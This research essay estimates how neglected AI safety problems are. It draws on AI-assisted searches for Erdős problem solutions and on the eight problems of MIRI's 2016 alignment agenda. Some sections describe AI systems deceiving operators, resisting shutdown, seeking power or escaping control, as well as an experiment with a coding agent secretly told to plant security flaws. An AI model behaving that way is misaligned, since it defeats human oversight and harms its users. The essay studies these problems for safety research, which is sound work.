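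Harzing also found that researchers can keep citing an uncorrected rate after it has been corrected. In 1990, a news item in *Science* reported that 55% of papers published from 1981 to 1985 had received no citations within five years. David Pendlebury, the analyst who had supplied the data, soon replied that the figure included editorials, obituaries and other items that few people would cite. Over 365 articles in Web of Science cite the news item or its 1991 sequel. The reply and a later article repeating its argument have 127 citations, and only around 40 of those represent the criticism correctly and help to refute the original claim. Analysts should therefore make corrections before publishing a neglect rate, because many readers who see an uncorrected figure will never see the correction.

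A lack of citations can also mean that somebody settled a question. Discover describes a 2003 paper by the chemist Niklaas Buurma and colleagues on whether chemists could learn more about reactions by preventing a solvent from expanding or contracting. The experiments showed that they couldn't, and Buurma was proud to have written a "fully uncitable paper". An AI safety problem could have only one follow-up work for the same reason. If the minimum is three follow-up works, it will count as neglected even though researchers had good reason to leave it alone.

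### Published solutions to "open" Erdős problems

Mathematics offers a closer parallel to correcting a neglect rate. Paul Erdős posed a large number of problems across many papers, and Thomas Bloom maintains an online database of them. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the database listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open on October 31, 2025. In practice, "open" means roughly that at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one.

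Two of the paper's authors, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5 a link to each open problem or a screenshot of it. They told the model to look for a solution even though the problem was labeled open, or for significant partial progress if it couldn't find one. It found published solutions to 10 problems that the database had not marked as solved, and notable partial results for 10 others.

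Citation tracing can be impractical even when the citations exist. For example, Erdős and Ronald Graham posed problem 339, one of the solved problems, in a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and has roughly 700 citations. A person would have had to sort through the citing papers to find any that dealt with this problem. GPT-5 Pro, a version of the model that reasons for longer, found the solution on the first attempt.

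Problem 515 shows how a difference in vocabulary can hide a solution. It concerns entire functions, which are functions of complex numbers that are smooth everywhere. Erdős asked whether every entire function *f* that is not a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ.

A paper from the 1980s had answered the question without mentioning Erdős or the problem. It dealt with integrals of e^(−*F*), where *F* is any subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the center of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. The two questions are connected because the logarithm of |*f*| is subharmonic. If *F* = λ log|*f*|, then:

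e^(−*F*) = e^(−λ log|*f*|) = |*f*|^(−λ)

The later theorem therefore generalizes the listed problem, but a search for Erdős's wording or his integral would probably have missed it. Confirming the match also required careful reading. The logarithm falls to minus infinity wherever *f* is zero, so the theorem applies only because the paper's definition of "subharmonic" permits this. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that had already mentioned the connection, on page 27, but the database had not recorded it.

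Other matches were hard to find for different reasons. The solution to problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the supporting work was in an earlier paper in German. Even a published review of the 1961 paper did not mention the comment. For problem 750, GPT-5 had to add a step. Erdős had asked about graphs (networks of points and links) in which every group of *m* points includes nearly *m*/2 with no links between them. The paper GPT-5 found dealt with splitting nearly all of the *m* points into two sets with no links inside either one. The larger set contains nearly *m*/2 points, which is what Erdős wanted, but the result only partly answers the problem.

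The ten solutions amount to 0.9% of the problems in the database, so finding them lowered the share listed as open by less than one percentage point. The fall in the invented example, from 40% to 17.5%, was far larger. But mathematicians had already searched for solutions to these problems, which removed many of the easier cases. An analyst who starts with a raw citation count for an AI safety list can expect a larger drop from the first search.

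Bubeck and colleagues saw no case in which GPT-5 pretended to have found a correct solution in the literature, but it sometimes exaggerated partial progress. Such exaggeration could make AI safety problems look less neglected than they are, because follow-up work on them is usually partial.

Another of their examples shows that whether a model names earlier work can depend on the request. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 to solve a problem about error-correcting codes, and it produced half of the answer. They worked out the other half themselves, then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the full result nearly three years earlier. GPT-5's argument was the same as Alon's, but it had not cited his paper. When they asked a new session of GPT-5 Pro for any information about the problem, it named the paper.

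### A second search of the same database

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt, from December 2 to 9, 2025, to solve the 700 problems then open in Bloom's database. The team used Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia checked its own answers and kept 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and set aside the other 12 as ambiguous.

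| Verdict | Answers | Share of those graded |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, only 13 addressed the intended problem, and 9 of those 13 were for problems that already had published solutions. Aletheia found five of these solutions itself. For the other four, it worked out its own answer, and people later found an earlier solution in the literature.

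The hardest part of the project was finding out whether a solution was new and whether it addressed the intended problem. Feng and colleagues once believed that nine of Aletheia's solutions were new, but further literature checks reduced the number to four. None of the reductions came from mathematical errors. They still call their count of new results an upper limit, because more earlier solutions may turn up.

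Some of the old solutions were in places where few people would look. A 1981 paper answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently written without realizing that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's mathematical olympiad team. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to the conjecture in problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. Citation tracing has to start from the date of a list, so it would never find an answer that is older than the question.

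None of the nine problems was among the ten that GPT-5 had resolved. The GPT-5 search had covered every problem listed as open, so it had evidently missed a good deal. Ordinary capture–recapture doesn't apply here, because the database had stopped listing the ten solved problems as open before the later search. But ecologists have a version for fish that they remove from the lake instead of releasing. If two equally thorough catches yield *c*₁ and *c*₂ fish, the estimated total is:

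total = *c*₁² ÷ (*c*₁ − *c*₂)

With 10 and 9 solutions, this gives 100 ÷ 1 = 100 problems with overlooked solutions. Counting only the five solutions that Aletheia found in the literature gives 100 ÷ 5 = 20. Neither estimate is reliable, because the projects used different systems and had different aims. But the wide range shows that the 19 known cases are weak evidence of how many remain. A sharp drop from one search to the next would have been better evidence that few were left.

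The Erdős database has kept changing. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026, it listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them (41%) as solved. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a collection of open problems from many sources, had 633 Erdős problems labeled open on October 10, 2026. Its set of problems resolved during 2026 includes 40 from the Erdős database. These totals don't show how much of the change came from new proofs and how much from finding old ones. Yao and colleagues also took the "open" labels from the original sources without checking them. When they reviewed an earlier version of their set of resolved problems, they dropped one because its answer was already in the literature.

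### What carries over to AI safety

The Erdős studies are good evidence that a well-maintained list can contain problems with overlooked solutions, and that differences in vocabulary are one reason solutions are overlooked. Their percentages don't apply to AI safety lists, mainly because "solved" is a much stricter standard than "worked on". Mathematicians may have written dozens of papers about a problem that is still open, so the 62% of Erdős problems that were open in October 2025 were not all neglected. A neglect measure would count the ten problems for which GPT-5 found only partial results as having follow-up work. Because partial answers are more common than full solutions, a search for follow-up to an AI safety list should find more true matches per problem. It should also find more false matches, because a weakly related paper is easier to mistake for a partial answer than for a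 proof.

AI safety problems are also stated less precisely. Even in mathematics, 50 of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers didn't address the intended problem, often because a term had two legitimate meanings and the agent chose the wrong one. In other cases the problem itself was misstated. The database's version of problem 75, for example, repeats a mistake Erdős made when stating it in one of his papers. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research* that computer-checked proofs don't remove this difficulty, because a proof can be valid for a statement that doesn't capture the intended problem.

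Mathematicians can usually settle by deduction whether a result answers an earlier problem. Once they had checked the definition of "subharmonic", there was no doubt that the 1980s theorem answered problem 515. Deduction can't settle whether a paper on constrained reinforcement learning answers the 2016 problem of safe exploration, because the answer depends on how strict the criterion is. The false-positive rate in the correction formula is therefore likely to be higher for AI safety than for mathematics.

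People who study an AI safety list could easily adopt the Erdős database's practice of posting failed searches. Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others have begun to report when GPT-5 and other models could not find a solution to a particular problem. Bubeck and colleagues call this a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain one. For each AI safety problem that still looks neglected, researchers could post the search terms, databases and date.

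The value of such a certificate depends on the sensitivity of the search. In the invented example, a problem without citing follow-up has a 66% chance of having follow-up work somewhere. A search that finds none lowers that chance to 30% if its sensitivity is 0.8, and to about 10% if its sensitivity is 0.95. Repeating the same search adds almost no evidence, because it will probably miss the same papers.

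## What remains neglected: eight problems from a 2016 agenda

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 agenda, describes eight problems, each with a question, a review of earlier work and some suggestions for research. It is a useful test of the correction because Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues moved on to other work soon after writing it, so any later progress had to come mostly from researchers who may never have read it.

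The verdicts below are illustrative and don't come from a published count. They rest on a single reading, without the second coder and decoys that a proper study would use. Only impact measures and mild optimization had their own literature searches, so a lack of matches is weak evidence of neglect for the other six problems.

Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would keep working on systems far more capable than those of 2016, so a method couldn't rely on a system failing to discover some fact or strategy. They also had strong guarantees in mind, such as no significant mistakes after a certain period. A narrow criterion keeps this high standard, while a broad one also includes partial answers and methods for current systems.

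Half of the problems already had other names when the agenda appeared. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the agenda, included a chart of similar topics in *Concrete Problems* and MIRI's 2014 agenda. The chart matched ambiguity identification with distributional change, informed oversight with scalable oversight, environmental goals with reward hacking, and impact measures with negative side effects. It gave no counterpart for human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimization or instrumental incentives, so an analyst has to find later names for those elsewhere.

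### Keeping people in the loop

Inductive ambiguity identification is the problem of getting a system to detect when its training data doesn't determine how to classify a new case, and to alert a person. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a parable about a network the army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks came from sunny days and all those of American tanks from cloudy days, so the network had learned to classify them by brightness. A better system would detect that it had no examples of Soviet tanks under clouds and request a label.

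One approach in the agenda is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answers only when they all roughly agree. Otherwise it marks the case as ambiguous and asks a person for the label. Under certain conditions, the learner makes no critical errors and requests only a limited number of labels. But the known efficient methods worked only for simple sets of hypotheses that included a correct one.

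In a talk for MIRI, Taylor replaced the last condition with a weaker one. Let *P* be the true probability distribution over ways of labeling the data, and *Q* the distribution that the system starts with. For every labeling *f*:

*Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*) ÷ *k*

If *k* is 100 and a labeling has a true probability of 20%, the system must give it at least 0.2%, so the system can be badly wrong as long as it doesn't rule out the truth. Taylor and Ryan Carey posted early results on a research forum as "Bias-Detecting Online Learners" and "Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes". Neither title mentions ambiguity, and a citation index might not include either post.

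Delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand any decision to a person, generalizes the 2016 problem from asking for a label to asking for an action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a 2021 blog post by Vanessa Kosoy that uses this setup. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) had already listed a similar framework by Kosoy under the new heading "robust delegation".

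Recent work on language model agents covers an easier part of the problem, getting an agent to ask when a request is unclear. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested several trained versions of an agent on tasks with an ambiguous contact, and none learned to ask for clarification. The ambiguity in these tasks comes from the user's request, whereas the 2016 problem concerns gaps in the training data.

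Robust human imitation is the problem of training a system to imitate people doing complex and difficult work. In the agenda's formal version, the system trains on many of one person's answers to questions in ordinary language, then has to answer new questions as that person would. One proposal was to train a second system to tell the imitations from the real answers. But if the second system could judge grammar and not content, the first would learn only to write grammatical sentences.

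Language models have since settled much of the practical question. They first learn to predict text that people wrote, and they can answer difficult questions in ordinary language. Under a broad criterion, this generalizes the 2016 problem, because the models imitate many writers instead of one. A narrow criterion would also require a guarantee that the imitation stays reliable, and an analyst looking for such a guarantee would need to search under several names. For example, *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behavior, under "value learning", while the 2016 agenda discussed it under human imitation.

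Informed oversight is the problem of training a system to act in ways that help an overseer judge its performance. For example, a program that writes novels might plagiarize, which is easier to do than to detect. One suggestion was for the system to produce a report with each action, such as a list of the books a novel borrows from. Taylor and colleagues didn't know what form such a report should take if the system could also misbehave in ways nobody had thought of.

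Much has been written on this problem since the agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 17 outputs on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an overseer checks a model's written reasoning, and 6 on debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. It also lists 4 on weak-to-strong generalization, which uses weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 people work on it full time. These counts are approximate. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a reader from one of the groups covered pointed out that three outputs in that group's section had made-up titles.

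Much of this work is now called "scalable oversight", a term whose meaning has changed. In *Concrete Problems*, it concerned feedback that was too expensive to give often. Taylor and colleagues distinguished it from informed oversight, in which feedback could be cheap but the system might be complex and deceptive. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the term for reliable supervision of systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. That is closer to informed oversight, the problem on MIRI's list, but Overman and Bayati credit *Concrete Problems*. A citation count would therefore attribute their paper to the wrong list.

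Debate addresses the same question as informed oversight, because competition between AI systems can reveal information that a weaker judge would otherwise miss. Overman and Bayati's method matches the problem less closely, since it supervises an agent that is already trained and does not train the agent to be easier to judge.

### Specifying goals and concepts

Generalizable environmental goals is the problem of getting a system to pursue a state of the world, such as a sandwich being in the room, instead of a pattern in its sensor readings. A robot rewarded when its camera shows a sandwich could earn the reward by putting a photograph of one in front of the camera.

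Taylor and colleagues sketched one approach. A person puts a sandwich in the room, which gives the system an example *G* of the desired state. The system learns a function φ that reduces each state of the world to a short list of features, and it scores a state *S* by its distance from the example:

*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖

If the features are those that best predict future observations, a printed photograph of a sandwich should score badly because moving the camera would reveal that it is a photograph. But a system could feed itself a simulation in which every future observation matched what a real sandwich would produce. The simulation and the real sandwich would then have nearly the same features and scores.

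The proposed remedy was to allow only features that change slowly. Just before entering the simulation, the system can still see that there is no sandwich, so its features are far from those of the desired state. To score well inside the simulation, the features would have to change suddenly, which the restriction would prevent. Taylor and colleagues considered this plausible but had not formalized or tested it.

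*Shallow review* lists ten outputs on natural abstractions, a theory of how systems form concepts and how people might translate between them. These appear under "ontology identification", a term MIRI had also used for its work on environmental goals. The review lists nine more outputs on extracting a model's true beliefs even when its output is deceptive. Both lines of research could supply part of a solution, because giving a system a goal about sandwiches requires finding its concept of a sandwich. Neither shows how to make the system pursue that goal, so they count only under a broad criterion.

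Conservative concepts is the problem of training a classifier to exclude strange borderline cases. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and must make another should produce an ordinary one, not a tiny one that technically qualifies. It also shouldn't define screwdrivers so strictly that only the original 10,000 count. MIRI's announcement gives the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity would ask, while one with conservative concepts would assume that cats aren't food.

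The nearest later research is on defenses against adversarial attacks. It usually tries to make a classifier label altered inputs correctly, whereas a conservative classifier should reject anything unusual, even if it might belong to the class, so the two share only a topic. Work on anomaly detection might be closer, and Taylor and colleagues thought it would help. Calling the problem neglected would require searching that literature first.

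### Limiting side effects

Impact measures are penalties that make a system pursue its goal with few side effects. A system that builds a house for a homeless family shouldn't tear down the neighbors' houses for materials. But the house should still change the family's life, which is a large effect. The agenda discusses a penalty that compares the world with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A system could reduce that penalty by building the house and then locking the family out, so that their life changes less.

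Research continued under the name "side-effect avoidance". Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, developed attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers give the agent several auxiliary goals in addition to its task. The penalty for an action *a* in a situation *s* is the total change in how well the agent could pursue those goals, compared with an inactive baseline *a*₀:

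penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

*Q*ᵢ is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* after the action. Suppose the best expected scores on three goals are 10, 8 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and 4, 8 and 1 if it breaks an expensive machine. The penalty for breaking the machine would be 6 + 0 + 5 = 11.

Turner found that the method produced cautious but effective behavior even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. Designers therefore don't have to list the possible damage, which was the hard part. Turner tested the method first in small grid worlds and then in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns develop on a grid under simple rules. The work addresses the same question as the agenda, although Turner introduces it with a quotation from *Concrete Problems*.

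*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) objected that impact measures work only in relatively simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. Overman and Bayati have since adapted AUP to language model agents by replacing the *Q*ᵢ with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, so the method doesn't need a full description of the world. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of:

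*U*(*s*, *a*) − λ × penalty(*s*, *a*)

*U* is how useful the agent considers the action, and λ sets the level of caution. If a code change has a utility of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.7, it scores 0.55 when λ is 0.5 and 0.2 when λ is 1. A minimal change with a utility of 0.3 and no penalty scores 0.3 in both cases, so the agent would choose it only when λ is 1. After each decision, λ rises if the action caused harm and falls slightly if it didn't, so that the rate of harm approaches a target that people set.

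Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough solution for each. In about half the cases, it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the thorough version. They scored each solution with ten calls to a weaker model and used the quick version as the safe baseline.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
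|---|---|---|
| Always the quick one | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% harm | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% harm | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough one | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept harm close to or below the target, but it solved considerably fewer problems. It also requires someone to find out whether each action did harm, and a baseline known to be safe. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it suits rare catastrophes less well, because it controls only the average rate of harm. It therefore addresses only a special case of the 2016 problem. In their review of research on side effects, they credit *Concrete Problems* and several later papers but not the MIRI agenda.

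Other recent work applies the idea to language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favors for one another at the expense of an absent team. Penalizing harmful favors reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1% in cases designed as traps, but it also reduced the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. That penalty requires someone to specify the harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to the original difficulty by testing whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals when the task never mentions the harm. It credits *Concrete Problems* with identifying the side-effects problem.

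None of these works solves the puzzle of the locked house. Taylor and colleagues suggested separating the two kinds of consequences by their cause. Consequences of the system having achieved its goal, such as a family moving in, would probably be intended, while others, such as the loss of the neighbors' houses, probably would not. They noted that this division is imperfect, since the house might later collapse because of a bad design. The literature search found no attempt to develop the suggestion, so it remains a possible gap within an active problem.

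### Not trying too hard

Mild optimization is the problem of designing a system that achieves its goal well enough and then stops. A system told to make 1,000 paper clips shouldn't use every available resource to make sure it has counted them correctly.

A simple answer is satisficing, which means accepting the first plan that meets some threshold. But if the goal is at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan a clever system considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the threshold. Taylor had proposed quantilizers, which choose at random from, say, the top 1% of possible actions. Any action is then at most 100 times as likely as it would be in a random choice from all of them, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as great. The difficulty is finding a set of actions that is very safe to choose from at random but whose top 1% still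 achieve the goal.

LessWrong's *Mild optimization* lists 13 other names for this problem, including "soft optimization", "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation". LessWrong also links to forum posts on the subject from 2019 to 2023. *My lab's small AI safety agenda* uses another name, "non-optimizing agents", for systems that aim at a desired level instead of a maximum. The lab planned to build and test versions of standard learning algorithms that work this way, so its project addresses the same problem.

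Some recent theory also supports the idea. In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can use the same kind of reward to improve on the current situation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a limit on optimization because nobody can know beforehand at what point more of it becomes harmful. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents an agent's optimizing power as a number, so researchers can study how outcomes change as that power grows. These papers explain why a limit could help, but limiting capabilities is a weaker solution than the agenda wanted. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that many systems are mild only because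 they lack resources, and that this protection disappears as they improve.

The search also returned a false match. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) uses satisficing to model goals in living systems, such as an animal that needs enough food to survive the night. It shares the term "satisficing" with mild optimization, and also a method, because it compares its model with reinforcement learning algorithms. But it doesn't address the danger of a powerful system trying too hard.

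*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, is the only work here known to cite the agenda, and it is skeptical of mild optimization. It discusses satisficers and quantilizers under "limited optimization" and says they are unlikely to be worth their drawbacks, because they would restrict an agent's planning everywhere, even where strong planning is harmless. It calls another approach more promising, in which an agent plans only a short way ahead and relies on an overseer's approval for the longer term. The 2016 agenda discussed a similar idea, but under informed oversight. *Shallow review* found only four outputs on mild optimization in 2025.

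### Removing the incentive to seize control

Many different goals give a system reasons to acquire resources, deceive its operators and avoid shutdown, because these actions help achieve almost any goal. Averting instrumental incentives is the problem of designing systems that reliably lack such motives. One version of the problem is to design a shutdown switch that the system has no reason to press or to stop others from pressing. Taylor and colleagues also wanted the system to preserve the switch and to have accurate beliefs about how its actions affect the switch. They knew of no design that met all of these conditions.

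Later researchers mostly use the terms "corrigibility" and "power-seeking". Turner proved that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid deactivation. His proof explains why the incentives arise but doesn't remove them. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems whatever they want when that takes few resources, so that they have less to gain by escaping control. It compares this to feeding people so that they don't have to steal. The proposal could reduce the incentive to escape for systems whose wants are easily met, but it wouldn't help with a system that wanted something requiring many resources.

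*Shallow review* lists ten outputs on theories of how powerful systems will behave, including whether they will seek power, and nine on other aspects of corrigibility. *Orthodox Problems*, on the review's website, sorts research agendas by the core problem they could address. It lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values but only 6 for corrigibility. The 2016 problem is active under a broad criterion. A narrow criterion requires a general method for removing the incentives, and none of these works provides one or claims to be close.

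### The eight verdicts

"Unknown" in this table means that establishing whether the work cites the agenda would require checking the references of a whole line of research.

| Problem | Closest later work | Does it cite the agenda? | Relation to the 2016 question | Does the verdict depend on the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Delegative reinforcement learning | Unknown | Special case or generalization | Yes |
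| Robust human imitation | Language models trained on human text | Unknown | Special case or generalization | Yes |
| Informed oversight | Debate and chain-of-thought monitoring | Unknown | Same question | No |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Natural abstractions and extraction of beliefs | Unknown | Special case or generalization | Yes |
| Conservative concepts | Adversarial robustness | Unknown | Same topic only | No |
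| Impact measures | Turner; Overman and Bayati | Both credit *Concrete Problems* | Same question | No |
| Mild optimization | Non-optimizing agents | Unknown, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* does | Same question | No |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Research on power-seeking and corrigibility | Unknown | Special case or generalization | Yes |

If one follow-up work is enough for a problem not to count as neglected, one of the eight problems is neglected under the broad criterion (12.5%) and five are under the narrow criterion (62.5%). Neither figure is a corrected neglect rate, because those five are among the six problems that did not get their own searches. A proper search for each problem could easily lower both figures.

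### Why the original researchers stopped

MIRI had planned to spend about half of its research time on the new agenda but had largely moved on within about a year. It reported in mid-2017 that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the four authors, had left. In its review of 2017, MIRI explained that the problems were highly important but had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research.

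Taylor, who officially led the work, spent most of September 2016 to April 2017 on other things, including a theory of how to reason about unproved mathematical statements. Taylor thought progress was slow mainly because the problems were very difficult. The group had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong intuition about how a solution would work. The usual argument was that an existing method had a flaw and that people somehow did better.

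The problems were also a worse fit than expected for Taylor's preference for theory, because it wasn't clear what would count as a solution. For environmental goals, Taylor doubted that the problem even had a recognizable mathematical statement. Work on ambiguity identification had gone furthest, but in retrospect it looked like a dead end. Taylor wasn't highly confident of that.

This is good evidence about why MIRI dropped the problems, but weaker evidence that nobody could make progress on them, since a different method might have worked. Turner's work on impact measures and the later work on oversight relied heavily on experiments, which Taylor had been less inclined to do.

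MIRI's progress scores fit Taylor's account. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI, 2017) rated research areas from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). It classed most work on the agenda as error tolerance or value specification. In 2016, these areas scored 1 and 2, although MIRI had predicted 3 for both. Logical uncertainty, an older area of MIRI's research, scored 5. However, MIRI was judging its own work, and the scores also cover research outside the agenda.

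### Sorting what is left by cause

The remaining gaps need different responses. A funder might pay for a first attempt at a problem that nobody has tried, but should want a new idea before paying for a second attempt at one that people have tried and abandoned. The number of follow-up works alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

| Cause | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| A change in AI systems overtook the premise | Current systems already do what the problem called for, or no longer have the feature it assumed |
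| The problem was too vague to start on | Informed readers disagree about what would count as an answer |
| Researchers tried and stopped without publishing | Drafts, grant reports, forum posts or interviews describe an attempt |
| The problem depends on another unsolved problem | Separate attempts stop at the same missing step |
| Nobody tried | The problem is clear and feasible, but thorough searches and interviews turn up no attempt |

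Robust human imitation is the clearest case of a problem whose premise is out of date. In 2016, nobody knew whether imitation could extend to complex work, and the agenda considered techniques that language models have since surpassed. Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning after training them on human text, so the strongest systems no longer only imitate. A guarantee that an imitator never departs from human behavior would cover less of what these systems do, though it could still be useful for a system built to imitate.

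Conservative concepts was probably neglected because it was too vague. Taylor and colleagues admitted that they didn't know what a reasonable conservative concept was, or whether the idea picked out a natural category. An analyst could test this explanation by giving several experts the screwdriver example and ten proposed solutions, then asking which ones address the problem. Vagueness would be a likely cause if the experts couldn't agree, but if they agreed easily, the neglect would need another explanation.

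The formal work on ambiguity identification is the best-documented case of an abandoned attempt. Part of it appeared on a public forum, but someone who read only journals and conference papers would not find it and might conclude that nobody had tried. Other attempts may have left no public trace. From early 2017, MIRI increasingly kept its research results private. It explained in that year's strategy update that one reason was that some results might also speed up the development of powerful AI. *Shallow review* used only public information, so for MIRI's own problems, the most informative next step may be to ask former staff.

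The environmental goals problem depends on another unsolved problem, because a system can't pursue a sandwich in the world until someone can identify its concept of a sandwich. Active research on natural abstractions, which addresses this missing step, supports this explanation for the neglect. Mild optimization similarly depends on work on instrumental incentives. A mild system might build or hire a second system that isn't mild, so Taylor and colleagues expected progress on instrumental incentives to make the problem much simpler. In such cases, funding research on the missing step may do more good than funding research on the problem itself.

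None of the eight problems clearly belongs in the last row, but some of the agenda's narrower suggestions might. One was to penalize a system for displaying more intelligence than a task needs, so that it reaches its goal quickly and wastes little. In 2016, Taylor and colleagues knew of no one who had tried to penalize excessive optimization. The later works on mild optimization described above don't use this kind of penalty either. An analyst would need to search for it specifically before concluding that nobody has tried it.

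Mild optimization also shows that researchers may leave a problem alone because they have considered it and think the drawbacks of a solution would be too great. Such doubts don't always stop the work. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka, who supported a grant to Turner because of how Turner did research, while doubting that impact measures would help much with the core problems of alignment. A grant therefore doesn't show that the funder considered the problem promising.

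### Power-averseness, rated highly neglected in 2022

Experts can also overlook related work. In 2022, Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks rated open problems in AI safety by importance, neglectedness and tractability. They gave the highest neglectedness rating to power-averseness, which means getting models to avoid gaining more power than they need. They wrote that only a handful of people were working on it. Apart from their own work on limits and penalties for power, they mentioned some research on power-seeking and on resistance to shutdown, but "otherwise no attempt at power-averseness".

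AUP was already more than three years old when Turner's dissertation, which has "avoiding power-seeking" in its title, appeared in May 2022. AUP penalizes any change in an agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, including an increase. Suppose taking control of a factory would raise the attainable scores on three goals from 10, 8 and 6 to 30, 25 and 20. The penalty would be 20 + 17 + 14 = 51, far more than for breaking the machine. AUP therefore in effect penalizes gaining power, although most of the work on it appeared under the name "side effects".

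The rating was still reasonable in some respects. Turner acknowledged having no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power. AUP also penalizes a loss of ability as much as a gain, so it targets power less directly than the methods Woodside and Hendrycks wanted, such as models that predict how much power a task requires before an agent begins, or models that are themselves averse to power. AUP counts as an existing attempt at a power penalty under a broad criterion, but under a narrow one it was a related method and the problem was as neglected as they thought.

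The present state of this problem is unclear. *Shallow review* covers relevant research on power-seeking and corrigibility but has no heading for power-averseness. Much of that research predicts or diagnoses the behavior instead of preventing it. Overman and Bayati's version of AUP works with current language models, and they also tested it on text-based games that label unethical choices. In one game, it reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 10.9%, with a target of 10%. Those violations included deception and stealing, but the experiment wasn't designed to limit power. The result suggests that researchers could try a similar penalty on power today if they had a way to measure power.

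The claim that power-averseness is neglected in 2026 has no dedicated search to support it. Such a search should include the exact term and also "side effects", "low impact", "corrigibility", "shutdown" and "empowerment". It should count work on measuring power separately from work on limiting it, because progress on the first could otherwise hide a lack of progress on the second.

### What a failed search adds

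How much a failed search raises the chance of neglect depends on its sensitivity *s*, which varies with the kind of work it could have found. With a false-positive rate of *f*:

odds of neglect after a failed search = odds before × (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

Suppose an analyst initially considers neglect and follow-up equally likely, and *f* is 0.1. For work in familiar vocabulary, the search might have a sensitivity of 0.8. A failed search then multiplies the odds of neglect by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, which raises its probability from 50% to 82%. If any follow-up would be under an unfamiliar name, the sensitivity might be only 0.3. A failed search then multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, which raises the probability to 56%.

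The search can't show whether someone attempted a problem without publishing or nobody attempted it. Any match would be false, and false matches are equally likely in both cases, so the odds that someone tried stay the same however many databases the analyst searches. For a group such as MIRI, which kept much of its research private, only the people involved can say whether they tried.
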